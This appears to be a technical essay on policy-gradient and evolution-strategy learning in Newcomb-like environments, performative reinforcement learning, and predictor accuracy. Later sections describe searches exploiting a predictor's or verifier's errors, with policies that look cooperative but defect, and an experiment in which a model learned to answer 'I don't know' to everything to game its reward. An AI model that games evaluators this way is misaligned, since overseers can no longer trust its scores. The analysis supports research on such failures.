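An action-level policy gradient estimates only the first row. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, draws an action, observes the reward and multiplies it by the derivative of the log-probability of that action. At q = 0.5 this derivative is 2 for one-boxing and −2 for two-boxing. The two actions are equally likely and earn 5 and 10 on average, so the expected estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −5. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change its expected value. The learner therefore lowers q, the predictor responds, and the return falls from 7.5 towards 5. Bell and colleagues' theorem gives the same direction for value-based learners.

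The missing row comes from the standard proof's assumption that the reward and transition terms do not depend on θ. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it, the proof differentiates the value of a policy and drops the derivatives of those terms. In a predictor environment, these derivatives are not zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that dropping them is useful because an agent can then improve its policy by sampling from the world, without a model of it.

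A more general version of the theorem appears in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025). It covers the average of any quantity f(x, θ) that depends both on a random draw x and directly on the parameters:

∇E[f(x, θ)] = E[f(x, θ) ∇ log π(x)] + E[∇f(x, θ)]

In ordinary reinforcement learning, x is a sequence of states and actions, f is its return, and the second term is zero. In Newcomb's problem, the second term is the response part.

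The same theorem explains when an evolution strategy computes the wrong gradient. An evolution strategy is a kind of policy gradient that randomly draws a whole parameter vector instead of an action, and like REINFORCE, it uses only the first term. This is correct when the predictor examines the candidate, because the return then depends only on the vector drawn. When the predictor examines the centre, the return also depends directly on θ, so the gradient needs the second term too. Without it, the expected update per unit of q is −5.

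How the total divides between the parts depends on the predictor. If the predictor has the agent's random seed, the total is still +5, but the action part is +5 and the response part is 0, so REINFORCE learns to one-box.

Leaving out the response part is sometimes harmless. In Death in Damascus, an agent stays in Damascus with probability q, and it survives and receives a reward of 10 if Death goes to the city the agent did not choose. Its average return is 20q(1 − q). Both parts of the gradient equal 10 − 20q, so an action-level method moves in the right direction with half the correct slope. In Newcomb's problem, the omission is harmful because the response part is larger than the other part and has the opposite sign.

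A predictor that reads the policy's weights can respond to weight changes that leave every action probability the same. When it does, the action part of the gradient is zero for those changes but the response part is not, so an evolution strategy will move the weights in those directions and a policy gradient will not.

With many decisions per episode, the response part also includes changes in the transition probabilities. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the deployed policy. The full gradient contains derivatives of the environment's response, which the learner does not know. Chen and Huang avoid estimating these derivatives separately by scoring mirrored pairs of policies, each in the environment that responds to it. They perturb tables of action probabilities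 instead of network weights, and choose perturbations that keep each state's probabilities summing to 1. In Newcomb's problem, without their extra term to encourage randomness, a single exactly scored pair gives the correct slope of 5.

Another approach is to correct the policy gradient directly. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the policy-gradient theorem for environments that shift with the policy and build an algorithm on it. This kind of method has to account for the environment's response explicitly, which scoring whole policies does not require.

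### One update, worked through

Suppose q is the only parameter, the centre is 0.5, σ = 0.1, and the noise consists of two made-up mirrored pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, each score is the candidate's exact average return.

| Noise ε | Candidate's q | Score if the predictor reads the candidate | Score if the predictor reads the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | 0.62 | 8.10 | 6.90 |
| −1.2 | 0.38 | 6.90 | 8.10 |
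| +0.5 | 0.55 | 7.75 | 7.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 7.25 | 7.75 |

When the predictor reads the candidate, the noise weighted by score adds up to

1.2 × (8.10 − 6.90) + 0.5 × (7.75 − 7.25) = 1.69

Dividing by Nσ = 0.4 gives an estimated slope of 4.225, compared with the true slope of 5. The estimate is low because the squares of these four noise values average 0.845 rather than the expected 1. With a step size of 0.02, the centre moves from 0.5 to 0.5845 and its average return rises from 7.5 to 7.92.

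When the predictor reads the centre, the same noise gives −1.69 and an estimated slope of −4.225. The centre moves to 0.4155, and its average return falls to 7.08.

The accuracy of the estimate in this example depends heavily on the mirrored pairs. Suppose the four noise values were instead +1.2, −0.3, +0.5 and +0.2, without mirroring. With a predictor that reads the candidate, the scores would be 8.10, 7.35, 7.75 and 7.60, and the estimated slope would be 32.3. Most of that comes from multiplying the return of about 7.5 that all the candidates share by noise that happens to be mostly positive. Subtracting the mean score first reduces the estimate to 1.5, which is too low but much closer to the true slope.

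Real scores are also noisy. The true scores of the first pair in the table differ by 1.2, but two single episodes can differ by 15 if the predictor does not have the seed. With one episode per candidate, the search needs about 260 mirrored pairs before the true slope of 5 is two standard errors from zero. A single generation that moves towards two-boxing is therefore very weak evidence about what the search will eventually select.

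### Training language models to know what they know

A language model may answer a question correctly but, when asked separately, deny knowing the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses an evolution strategy to make the two outputs agree. The study has no Newcomb predictor, since nothing forecasts the model's behaviour and changes the payoffs in response, but agreement still can't be measured by scoring either output alone.

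Each candidate receives a trivia question in one prompt. In a separate prompt, it has to say yes or no to whether it knows the answer. The reward is one point for a correct answer plus one point for an accurate report:

| | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

Each of the 750 generations had 32 candidates, with a noise scale of 0.001, and each candidate was scored on 256 questions. The update standardised the scores within each generation, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then weighted each candidate's noise by its standardised score.

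The main measure, d′, compares how often a model answers yes about questions it gets right with how often it answers yes about questions it gets wrong. It converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first, so answering yes to everything doesn't raise a model's score. A d′ of 0 is chance level, and a d′ of 1 is moderate discrimination.

The study also includes models trained with supervised fine-tuning and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

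| Training | d′, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | d′, 3B | Accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% | 0.29 | 35.7% |
| Supervised | 0.40 | 38.8% | not run | not run |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 0.38 | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 0.87 | 35.0% |
| Evolution strategy | 0.93 | 41.9% | 1.02 | 51.2% |

The evolution strategy also raised d′ to about 0.9 in a 7B Qwen model and in Gemma and Llama models. For the 1.5B model, PPO used 1.63 times as much computation as the evolution strategy, and GRPO used 4.28 times as much. The comparison may favour the evolution strategy somewhat, because the tuning for reinforcement learning covered only three values of one setting.

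The gains carried over to three other sets of questions and to a new prompt that let the model reply "I don't know". In another test, the researchers first taught the 1.5B model invented facts, then ran the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy on them stayed near 51%. PPO and GRPO made the model forget most of the invented facts before measurably affecting its self-knowledge.

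The paper's reason for using an evolution strategy is that backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across the two prompts, which are separate inputs. An evolution strategy changes the weights and then scores the resulting behaviour, so one score can cover any number of prompts. This is a good reason to prefer it to ordinary supervised training, but a weaker reason to prefer it to reinforcement learning. A policy gradient can treat both outputs as actions and multiply the derivatives of both log-probabilities by the joint reward. In expectation, this gives the full gradient, because the reward depends on θ only through the two outputs. GRPO's large gains also show that reinforcement learning can make progress on the task.

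The supervised method is closer to an action-level learner in Newcomb's problem. It checks whether the model's direct answer was right and then trains the model to report that result. The direct answers determine the correct report, but the training gives no credit for changing them. This may partly explain why the supervised method's d′ reached only 0.40, though the methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

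Another experiment rewarded only the accuracy of the model's reports. The model learned to reply "I don't know" to every direct question, which made its reports easy to get right but reduced its accuracy on the questions to nearly zero. With a lower learning rate, accuracy on the questions fell only to 35.7%, and d′ reached 0.65. An evolution strategy can raise a score that depends on two behaviours by changing either one, and here it was easier to stop answering than to learn which answers were right.

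## What has been proved for environments that react to the policy

When the predictor examines each candidate, an evolution strategy follows the full slope of the return, including the predictor's response. That alone doesn't determine where the search stops or how many scores it needs. Most theorems on these questions come from performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) introduced in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, deploying a policy changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities. One of their examples is a recommender system, which changes who uses a platform and how they behave on it.

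### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(π; π′) be the return that policy π earns in the environment that has responded to π′. Mandal and colleagues define two goals:

- A policy π is *performatively optimal* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every policy π′. No other policy earns more in its own environment than π earns in its own.
- A policy π is *performatively stable* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′. No other policy would earn more in the environment that π has produced.

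In Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, suppose the predictor has responded to a policy that one-boxes with probability q′. A policy that one-boxes with probability q then earns 10q′ + 5(1 − q).

| | Always one-boxing earns | Always two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor has responded to one-boxing | 10 | 15 |
| Predictor has responded to two-boxing | 0 | 5 |

One-boxing is optimal because it earns 10 in the environment that results from it, while two-boxing earns 5 in the environment that results from two-boxing. But one-boxing isn't stable, because two-boxing would earn 15 when the box is full. For a single decision like this one, stability is equivalent to strong ratifiability, the condition in Bell and colleagues' theorem, so two-boxing is the only stable policy.

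The two goals can also differ when the best policy is a mixture. In Mandal and colleagues' example, an agent takes action *a* with probability θ and otherwise takes *b*. Action *a* gives a reward of ½ − cθ and *b* gives ½ + cθ, for some small positive c. Always taking *b* is stable and yields ½ per step. Choosing *a* with probability ¼ yields an average of ½ + c/8, because occasionally taking the worse action raises the reward for the better one.

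### Why retraining aims at the stable policy

In repeated retraining, a developer deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, trains the best policy for that environment, and deploys the result. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so existing methods work unchanged. If the process settles, the final policy is the best one for the environment it produced. Such a policy is called stable.

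In Newcomb's problem, this corresponds to the predictor described earlier, which studies the last deployed model. Retraining a one-boxer produces a two-boxer, even with an evolution strategy. The model remains a two-boxer after the next round, because two-boxing also pays more when the opaque box is empty.

To prove that retraining converges in general, Mandal and colleagues assume that similar policies produce similar environments. They also subtract a quadratic penalty, with weight λ, that discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions. Retraining then approaches the stable policy of the penalised problem at a geometric rate, provided that

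λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p bound how quickly rewards and transitions change with the policy. In Newcomb's problem, with the payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this requires λ > 16. With a penalty that strong, the stable policy one-boxes about 49% of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since retraining reaches two-boxing here in one round with no penalty at all.

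### A search that aims at the optimal policy

Chen and Huang designed their zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe algorithm to find the performatively optimal policy instead. It searches over a table of action probabilities and adds an entropy bonus, again with weight λ, that rewards randomness. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw N random directions. In each direction, subtract the average change at every state, so that the probabilities there still sum to 1, and rescale the direction to length 1.
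2. For each direction u, score the policies π + δu and π − δu, each in the environment that responds to it. The number δ is the radius of the perturbation.
3. Estimate the gradient as S(A − 1)/(2Nδ) · Σ (V⁺ − V⁻)u, where A is the number of actions and V⁺ and V⁻ are the two scores.
4. At each state, find the action with the largest estimated gradient. Build a target policy that gives every other action a minimum probability Δ and this action the rest, then move the current policy a fraction β of the way towards the target.

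The floor Δ must be larger than δ so that perturbations can't make a probability negative. It also keeps the search away from policies that almost never take some action, where the slope of the entropy bonus becomes infinite. Chen and Huang prove that this region contains no stationary policies, the ones that no small change improves to first order. Since the search is meant to find stationary policies, a low enough floor excludes none of its targets.

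In Newcomb's problem with β = 0.01, Δ = 0.001, exact scores and no entropy bonus, the target always has q = 0.999. The first update moves q from 0.5 to about 0.505, and q reaches 0.99 after 400 updates. Doubling the prizes would not make q rise faster, because each update depends only on which action has the larger gradient.

### What the guarantee assumes

The error in the gradient estimate is at most of the order of

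ε_V/δ + log(N/η)/√N + δ

with probability at least 1 − η, where ε_V is the largest error in any score. The first term is evaluation error, which a small radius magnifies. The second is the error from trying only N directions, and the third comes from measuring a slope over a distance instead of at a point. Shrinking δ therefore helps only while the scores are accurate enough. At a radius of 0.0001, a scoring error of 0.01 can contribute as much as 100 to the first term.

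To get within ε of the optimum, Chen and Huang set δ in proportion to ε and require scores with errors of order ε² at most. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they need about ε⁻² iterations with about ε⁻² directions each, or about ε⁻⁴ policy evaluations. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by about 16, and the number of episodes by more than that, because each evaluation must also be more accurate.

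The theorem assumes that rewards and transitions change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the policy, that their derivatives are limited in the same way, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency D. These assumptions are enough to find a nearly stationary policy.

Reaching the optimum also requires an entropy bonus strong enough, relative to the environment's sensitivity, to make every stationary policy optimal. A restriction of this kind is hard to avoid. Mandal and colleagues point out that the problem is similar to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. Computing the best commitment in sequential versions of these games is NP-hard.

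In Newcomb's problem, with payoffs between 0 and 1, Chen and Huang's condition requires an entropy bonus with a weight of at least 3.77. At that weight, the policy that maximises return plus bonus one-boxes only 52% of the time, so the condition holds only when the bonus almost cancels the incentive to one-box. With a weight of 0.1, the best policy one-boxes 97% of the time. The algorithm should still find it, because return plus bonus has a single peak for any weight, but the general theorem no longer guarantees this.

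### The experiment against retraining

Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with repeated retraining in a simulation with five states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The reward for an action equaled the policy's probability of taking it in that state, so the agent got more reward for being predictable. The policy also affected the transitions. The entropy weight was 0.5, and both methods started from the uniform policy.

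The algorithm ran for 401 iterations with N = 1,000, β = 0.01, Δ = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001. It raised the return both with and without the entropy bonus, while retraining never left the uniform policy. In the environment that the uniform policy produces, every action gives a reward of ¼ and leads to each state equally often, so the entropy bonus makes uniform play the best response. An agent that always took the same action would receive a reward of 1 per step.

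Retraining would probably have failed from a different starting policy too. Suppose the initial policy takes one action 90% of the time in every state. If each round finds the exact best response, successive rounds reduce that probability to 65%, 49%, 39% and 33%, so the policy again approaches uniform play.

The theorem's guarantee of optimality does not cover the experiment. By symmetry, the uniform policy is also a stationary point of the full objective, which includes the environment's response. If the entropy bonus were strong enough for the theorem to apply, the uniform policy would have to be optimal, and it isn't. The algorithm probably moved away from the uniform policy because its update does not depend on the size of the gradient, so even a tiny estimation error is enough to favour one action.

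The experiment also avoided noise, the main practical difficulty. Chen and Huang computed the scores by value iteration, using the known rewards and transitions. In Newcomb's problem at q = 0.5, two policies perturbed by the radius they used differ in average return by only 0.0007, a tiny fraction of the noise in a single episode. Even with accurate scores, the run evaluated about 800,000 perturbed policies to improve a table of 20 probabilities.

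### Predictors with a sharp cut-off

A predictor that fills the box whenever q is at least 0.5 breaks Chen and Huang's first two assumptions. Moving q from 0.4999 to 0.5 changes the prize from 0 to 10, so the change in reward is not bounded by any fixed multiple of the change in the policy, and the reward has no derivative at q = 0.5. The predictor does not affect the requirement to visit every state.

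*Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) weakens the smoothness requirement. Its guarantee allows kinks in the average score, as long as the slope stays bounded. This would cover a predictor whose chance of filling the box rises in a straight line from 0 at q = 0.4 to 1 at q = 0.6, but not one that jumps at 0.5. The method can also use one new score per update instead of two, by subtracting the previous update's score.

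*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) allows jumps in the environment's response, but the goal is stability. The method produces a collection of policies, and the agent draws one at random at the start of each episode. However the environment responds, the collection approaches local stability, meaning that on average no small change to the policies would gain anything if the environment stayed fixed. The gap from local stability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

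Randomising over policies helps most when no single policy is stable. In a version of Death in Damascus where Death goes to whichever city the agent's policy favours, an agent with any single policy would do better in the other city. If the agent instead sets q, its probability of going to Damascus, to 0.51 or 0.49 with equal chances, it survives 49% of the time, compared with 50% for any fixed alternative in the same environments. In Newcomb's problem, however, this gap is 5 times the average of q, now the probability of one-boxing, with or without a cut-off, so Mandal's guarantee leads to two-boxing.

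### Environments that take time to respond

The theorems so far assume that the environment has finished responding to a policy before that policy is scored. If the environment adapts gradually and the search scores a policy too early, the score partly reflects the response to the previous policy.

Suppose the chance that the box is full starts at the centre's q and, before each episode, moves a tenth of the remaining way towards the candidate's q. In the first episode, the candidate's q makes up only a tenth of the prediction, so the slope of the score is 10 × 0.1 − 5 = −4. The slope becomes positive at the seventh episode, and by the forty-fourth it is 4.9, close to its full value of 5. If the search gives each candidate ten episodes, the direction of the update depends on how it weights those episodes.

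| Weighting of the ten episodes | Candidate's share in the prediction | Slope per unit of q |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.41 | −0.86 |
| Each counts half as much as the next | 0.61 | +1.08 |
| Only the last counts | 0.65 | +1.51 |

Using only the last episode gives the least biased estimate of the slope but discards nine tenths of the data. Giving each episode half the weight of the one after it is a compromise, and the resulting estimate is about as noisy as an average of three episodes.

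Liu, Li and Wai (2023) analyse this trade-off in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*. In performative prediction, the supervised-learning counterpart of performative reinforcement learning, a deployed model changes the data it later receives. Their algorithm deploys a randomly perturbed model, observes a run of samples while the population adapts, and uses a forgetting factor to weight later samples more heavily. If that factor is zero, the algorithm waits and uses only the last sample. Run length grows with the logarithm of the iteration number.

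The two timescales are the rates at which the perturbation radius and the step size shrink. A smaller radius reduces bias but makes the gradient estimate noisier, so the steps must shrink faster than the radius to average out the extra noise. After k iterations, the radius is proportional to k^(−1/6) and the step size to k^(−2/3).

The proof requires bounded losses, a smooth average loss, and a response that varies continuously with the model. The influence of earlier models on the population must also decay geometrically, so the proof does not cover a predictor that never revises its initial estimate of the policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about d²/ε³ samples to bring the expected squared length of the gradient below ε, where d is the number of parameters. Comparable methods need about d/ε² samples when the data do not depend on the model.

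Search in these environments needs more samples partly because a standard way of reducing noise no longer works. In a fixed environment, a search can score two parameter vectors on the same sample, so that most of the noise cancels. Here the sample depends on the vector. In Newcomb's problem, reusing a candidate's box to score the centre would cancel the prize and leave a slope of −5, which favours two-boxing. Sharing a random seed is safe if the simulator uses it to fill the box separately for each policy, for example by drawing one number between 0 and 1 and filling the box for any policy whose q exceeds it.

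Liu and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in a one-parameter simulation where the data moved halfway towards their new distribution at each step. Their algorithm converged to a stationary point, but the version that did not wait failed to do so, and the version that reused samples settled at a point that was not stationary. In a second simulation, a seller set prices for five goods while demand adapted by a tenth per step. The algorithm earned more than both the version that did not wait and a gradient method that ignored the customers' response.

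### Estimating the response separately

Basu and colleagues keep the policy gradient and add the missing terms. With A now standing for the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, their gradient is

E[Σ γᵗ (A · (∇log π + ∇log P) + ∇r)]

where P is the probability of the next state and r is the reward. In Newcomb's problem, the ∇log π term gives the action part of the gradient and ∇r gives the response part. The learner needs derivatives of the environment's response to use this formula, and Basu and colleagues work out the case where the transitions and rewards have known mathematical forms.

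In a gridworld, averaged over 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations, their method reached a return of about 18, while Mandal and colleagues' retraining method stayed near 0. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For those known forms and without an entropy bonus, it allows a final shortfall of R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward. If rewards are never negative, every policy meets this guarantee, because none can fall short by more than that.

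Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, instead measure the response directly. They assume that the loss function is known, so data from the current population are enough to calculate the action part of the gradient, which is how a small change in the model would affect the loss if people did not react. To get the response part, they deploy the model with one parameter changed at a time and measure how people's reaction alters the loss.

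Before accepting a step, the method deploys the proposed model and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. If they differ too much, it rejects the step and tries a shorter one. For example, with the cut-off predictor and q = 0.6, the local slope predicts a gain of 0.75 from lowering q to 0.45, but the trial deployment would show a fall from 12 to 2.75. The theorem still requires a smooth response. Each iteration also needs a separate deployment for every parameter, which is feasible for a pricing rule with five parameters but not for a neural network with millions.

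## Predictors that make mistakes

Most of the calculations so far have used a predictor that knows each candidate's q exactly. A real predictor is sometimes wrong, and the more often it is wrong, the less a candidate gains by one-boxing. Let the predictor accuracy α be the probability that the predictor is right about a policy that always takes the same action. It then fills the box with probability α for a policy that always one-boxes and 1 − α for one that always two-boxes. If the probability changes in a straight line between these two cases, a policy that one-boxes with probability q finds the box full with probability

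q(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

and its whole-policy score is

B[q(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + A(1 − q)

The score changes with q at the rate B(2α − 1) − A. A search therefore selects one-boxing when

α > (1 + A/B)/2

This is equivalent to the earlier condition w > A/B, because such a predictor behaves like one that reads the candidate a fraction 2α − 1 of the time and otherwise guesses with 50/50 odds.

| Prize in the full opaque box (B) | Sure prize (A) | Accuracy above which one-boxing scores higher |
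|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.5005 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.75 |

The threshold applies when the search follows average returns and the prediction takes effect before scoring ends. Ranking the candidates instead can change the threshold.

The formula goes back at least to Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), which used it to show that a Newcomb problem needs a predictor only slightly better than chance. For Lewis, a committed two-boxer, an accuracy of 0.5005 was the point where two theories of rational choice start to disagree. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, although Neal doubts this. A parameter search that could measure the average payoffs would one-box at 60% accuracy, because one-boxers would average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000.

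Lewis's version also covers a predictor that recognises one kind of policy better than the other. The relevant accuracy is then the unweighted average of its accuracy on one-boxers and its accuracy on two-boxers, which can differ a lot from the share of all forecasts that are right. In one of Neal's examples, 15% of people are one-boxers, and the predictor sorts people into two groups and forecasts the more common choice in each. It correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers, an average of 81%, and 87% of people overall. A predictor that forecast two-boxing for everyone would be right for 85% of people, but its average would be 50% and it would give nobody a reason to one-box.

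### An agent that knows the accuracy

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* includes a simulation with prizes of 10 and 1 and a predictor that follows the formula above. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions under uncertainty. When an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it picks the policy with the best worst-case expected return. The simulated agent calculates the expected return of each policy in a list with different values of q, then draws an action from the best one.

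The researchers varied the predictor's accuracy, α, from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the optimal policy, always one-boxing when α was above 0.55 and never when it was below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns an average reward of 5.5, so any one-boxing rate is optimal.

According to the paper's abstract, the agent outperforms classical decision theory agents in Newcomb's problem, but the researchers support this comparison with an argument rather than a simulation. A causal agent would two-box whatever the predictor's accuracy, so at α = 0.9 it would average 2, while the infra-Bayesian agent averaged 9. An evidential agent would also one-box, but the researchers object that it misrepresents the causal structure and can go wrong in similar problems. The classical agents they did simulate were Bayesian learners in bandit problems without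 a predictor.

This agent one-boxes because its world model already contains the payoff table, the predictor's accuracy and the rule by which the prediction depends on q. It has nothing to learn, so its choice is not evidence of what a search by score would do. With no uncertainty left, the worst case equals the ordinary average, and any agent that used the same model to maximise expected return over policies would make the same choices. The simulation confirms that an agent with a correct model of policy dependence acts on it, but gives no evidence about whether a search that has to discover the dependence from returns would succeed.

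### How many episodes the comparison needs

Suppose a search compares a policy that always one-boxes with one that always two-boxes and runs each for n episodes. The one-boxer earns B when the predictor is right and nothing when it is wrong. The two-boxer earns A when the predictor is right and B + A when it is wrong. Their average returns are αB and (1 − α)B + A, which differ by B(2α − 1) − A.

For both policies, the only thing that varies between episodes is whether the box contains B, so the variance of a single episode's return is B²α(1 − α). If the episodes are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2B²α(1 − α)/n). Setting the true difference equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives

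n = 8B²α(1 − α) / (B(2α − 1) − A)²

The table gives the result, rounded up, with the policy that scores higher.

| Accuracy | Prizes 10 and 1 | Prizes 10 and 5 | Prizes $1,000,000 and $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2, one-boxing | 8, one-boxing | 2, one-boxing |
| 0.8 | 6, one-boxing | 128, one-boxing | 4, one-boxing |
| 0.6 | 192, one-boxing | 22, two-boxing | 49, one-boxing |
| 0.56 | 4,928, one-boxing | 14, two-boxing | 140, one-boxing |
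| 0.51 | 313, two-boxing | 9, two-boxing | 5,538, one-boxing |

With prizes of 10 and 1, each policy needs about 2 episodes at α = 0.9, 192 at 0.6 and 4,900 at 0.56. The noise is almost the same at 0.6 and 0.56, but the difference in average return falls from 1 to 0.2, and this fivefold drop multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 25. The formula is rough when n is very small, but two episodes per policy at α = 0.9 still rank the policies correctly about 95% of the time.

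Candidates in a real generation are usually much more alike than this. At α = 0.9, two candidates with q = 0.45 and q = 0.55 need about 410 episodes each.

Near the threshold, a search that picks the worse disposition loses little return. At α = 0.56 the one-boxer averages 5.6 and the two-boxer 5.4, so a search that can't tell them apart loses at most 0.2 per episode. The mistake matters more to someone who wants to know which disposition the search will produce, perhaps because the policy will later face a better predictor. Runs with different random seeds may well end in different dispositions near the threshold, so a single run is weak evidence of how the next will end.

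Sharing random numbers between the two policies can reduce or increase the number of episodes needed to compare them. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study how to check proposed updates to an agent when deployment changes the agent's environment. They point out that matched randomness makes a comparison less noisy if the two returns tend to rise and fall together. In Newcomb's problem, whether they do depends on which random number the policies share. The safe method described earlier shares only the number that decides whether each policy's own box is filled, so the two boxes are often full or empty together. With prizes of 10 and 1, the comparison at α = 0.6 then needs 64 episodes per policy instead of 192. If the simulator instead makes the predictor err in the same episodes for both policies, each error empties the one-boxer's box and fills the two-boxer's,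 so the returns move in opposite directions and the comparison needs 384 episodes per policy.

### Random errors

The threshold formula assumes that mistakes are random, meaning that the predictor is equally likely to misjudge any two policies that behave alike. Such mistakes shrink the predictor's response to q by the factor 2α − 1 and add noise to the scores, but they don't give the search another way to raise the expected score.

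Commitments can still work despite a good deal of this kind of error. Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem in which each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's, and that even a poor replica of a person can predict well enough. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies a noisy case in which two players submit policies that observe only one number, the apparent difference between the two policies. Each policy cooperates if this number is no greater than its cut-off, and the number is the true difference between the two cut-offs plus random noise. Cooperating gives the other player G, and defecting gives the defector 1.

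Suppose the noise is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and both cut-offs are 1, so both players always cooperate. A player who lowers their cut-off by a small amount d defects with probability 2d, because the cut-off is lower by d and the policies also look d further apart. The player gains 2d from defecting. The other player also sees the policies as d further apart and defects with probability d, so the first player loses Gd. Lowering the cut-off therefore doesn't raise the player's payoff if G is at least 2. This condition stays the same when the noise has a wider range, provided the cut-offs rise to match.

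The shape of the noise matters. With normally distributed noise and G = 2, the players cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium between policies of this form. Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, learning may not reach it. In experiments, randomly initialised neural networks trained in turn against each other generally ended up defecting. Partial cooperation emerged only after pretraining that rewarded cooperation with copies.

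### Errors that a search can exploit

A predictor may instead rely on some feature of the parameters that usually accompanies one-boxing. In a collection of ordinarily trained policies, the feature and the behaviour might agree 95% of the time, so a test on that collection would give the predictor an accuracy of 0.95, far above the threshold of 0.55 for prizes of 10 and 1. But a search may be able to change the feature and the behaviour separately.

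| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Has the feature and one-boxes | 10 |
| Has the feature and two-boxes | 11 |
| Lacks the feature and one-boxes | 0 |
| Lacks the feature and two-boxes | 1 |

A policy scores highest when it looks like a one-boxer to the predictor but takes both boxes. Once the whole population consists of such policies, the predictor's accuracy has fallen from 95% to zero.

Most predictors would probably respond to behaviour as well as to the feature. If behaviour has weight w in the prediction and the feature has weight 1 − w, acquiring the feature always raises the score, but two-boxing raises it only if w is below the earlier threshold, A/B. With prizes of 10 and 1 and w = 0.05, the impostor, which has the feature but two-boxes, averages 10.5, while a one-boxer with the feature gets 10. With w = 0.2, the impostor averages 9, so the search should select policies that have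 the feature and one-box.

Language models seem to make both kinds of error when they predict what programs will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with class names hidden and 84% with every name scrambled. Newer models may well do better. Across all the models tested, accuracy was lower on programs that use randomness.

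Scrambling the names in a program does not change what the program does, and it lowered prediction accuracy only slightly on average. But it lowered Qwen 2.5 Coder's accuracy from 68.5% to 49.8% when the model answered without reasoning step by step, so the model's predictions probably depended partly on the names. A search over programs could exploit this by changing only the names.

High average accuracy gives little protection against this. Wang and colleagues prove that a verifier, which scores proposed policies, can have an arbitrarily small average error and still be wrong about every update that a search proposes. In their construction, the verifier swaps the values of two neighbouring policies in a long ranking, and the search always proposes replacing the better of the two with the worse. The construction is artificial because it assumes that the search moves toward the error, and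 the wrong update reduces the policy's value only slightly. But a search that selects policies by score does move toward errors that raise the score, and a wrong forecast in Newcomb's problem can change the payoff by the whole of B.

Learned predictors can easily make such errors. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) trained a network to forecast a policy's return from its responses to artificial inputs, then used the forecast's gradient to improve policies. They warn that following the gradient can move a policy into regions with few training examples, and suggest limiting the number of steps and periodically checking the real return. If a Newcomb predictor relied on artificial inputs like these, a policy could one-box on them and two-box in the real problem.

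Even a predictor that is never wrong about pure policies can make a mixed policy the best choice. If it runs three copies of the candidate without its random seed and goes by the majority, α is 1 for policies that always take the same action. But with prizes of 10 and 5, the best policy one-boxes only about 91% of the time. It finds the box full in 98% of episodes and averages 10.22, compared with 10 for always one-boxing. Neal likewise finds that someone facing several unreliable simulations of their own thoughts may do best to choose at random. The majority rule also makes two-boxing a local optimum, so a search that starts below about q = 0.09 and takes small steps will end there. The predictor can avoid both problems by filling the box with a probability equal to the share of copies that one-boxed, which makes the chance of a full box linear in q again.

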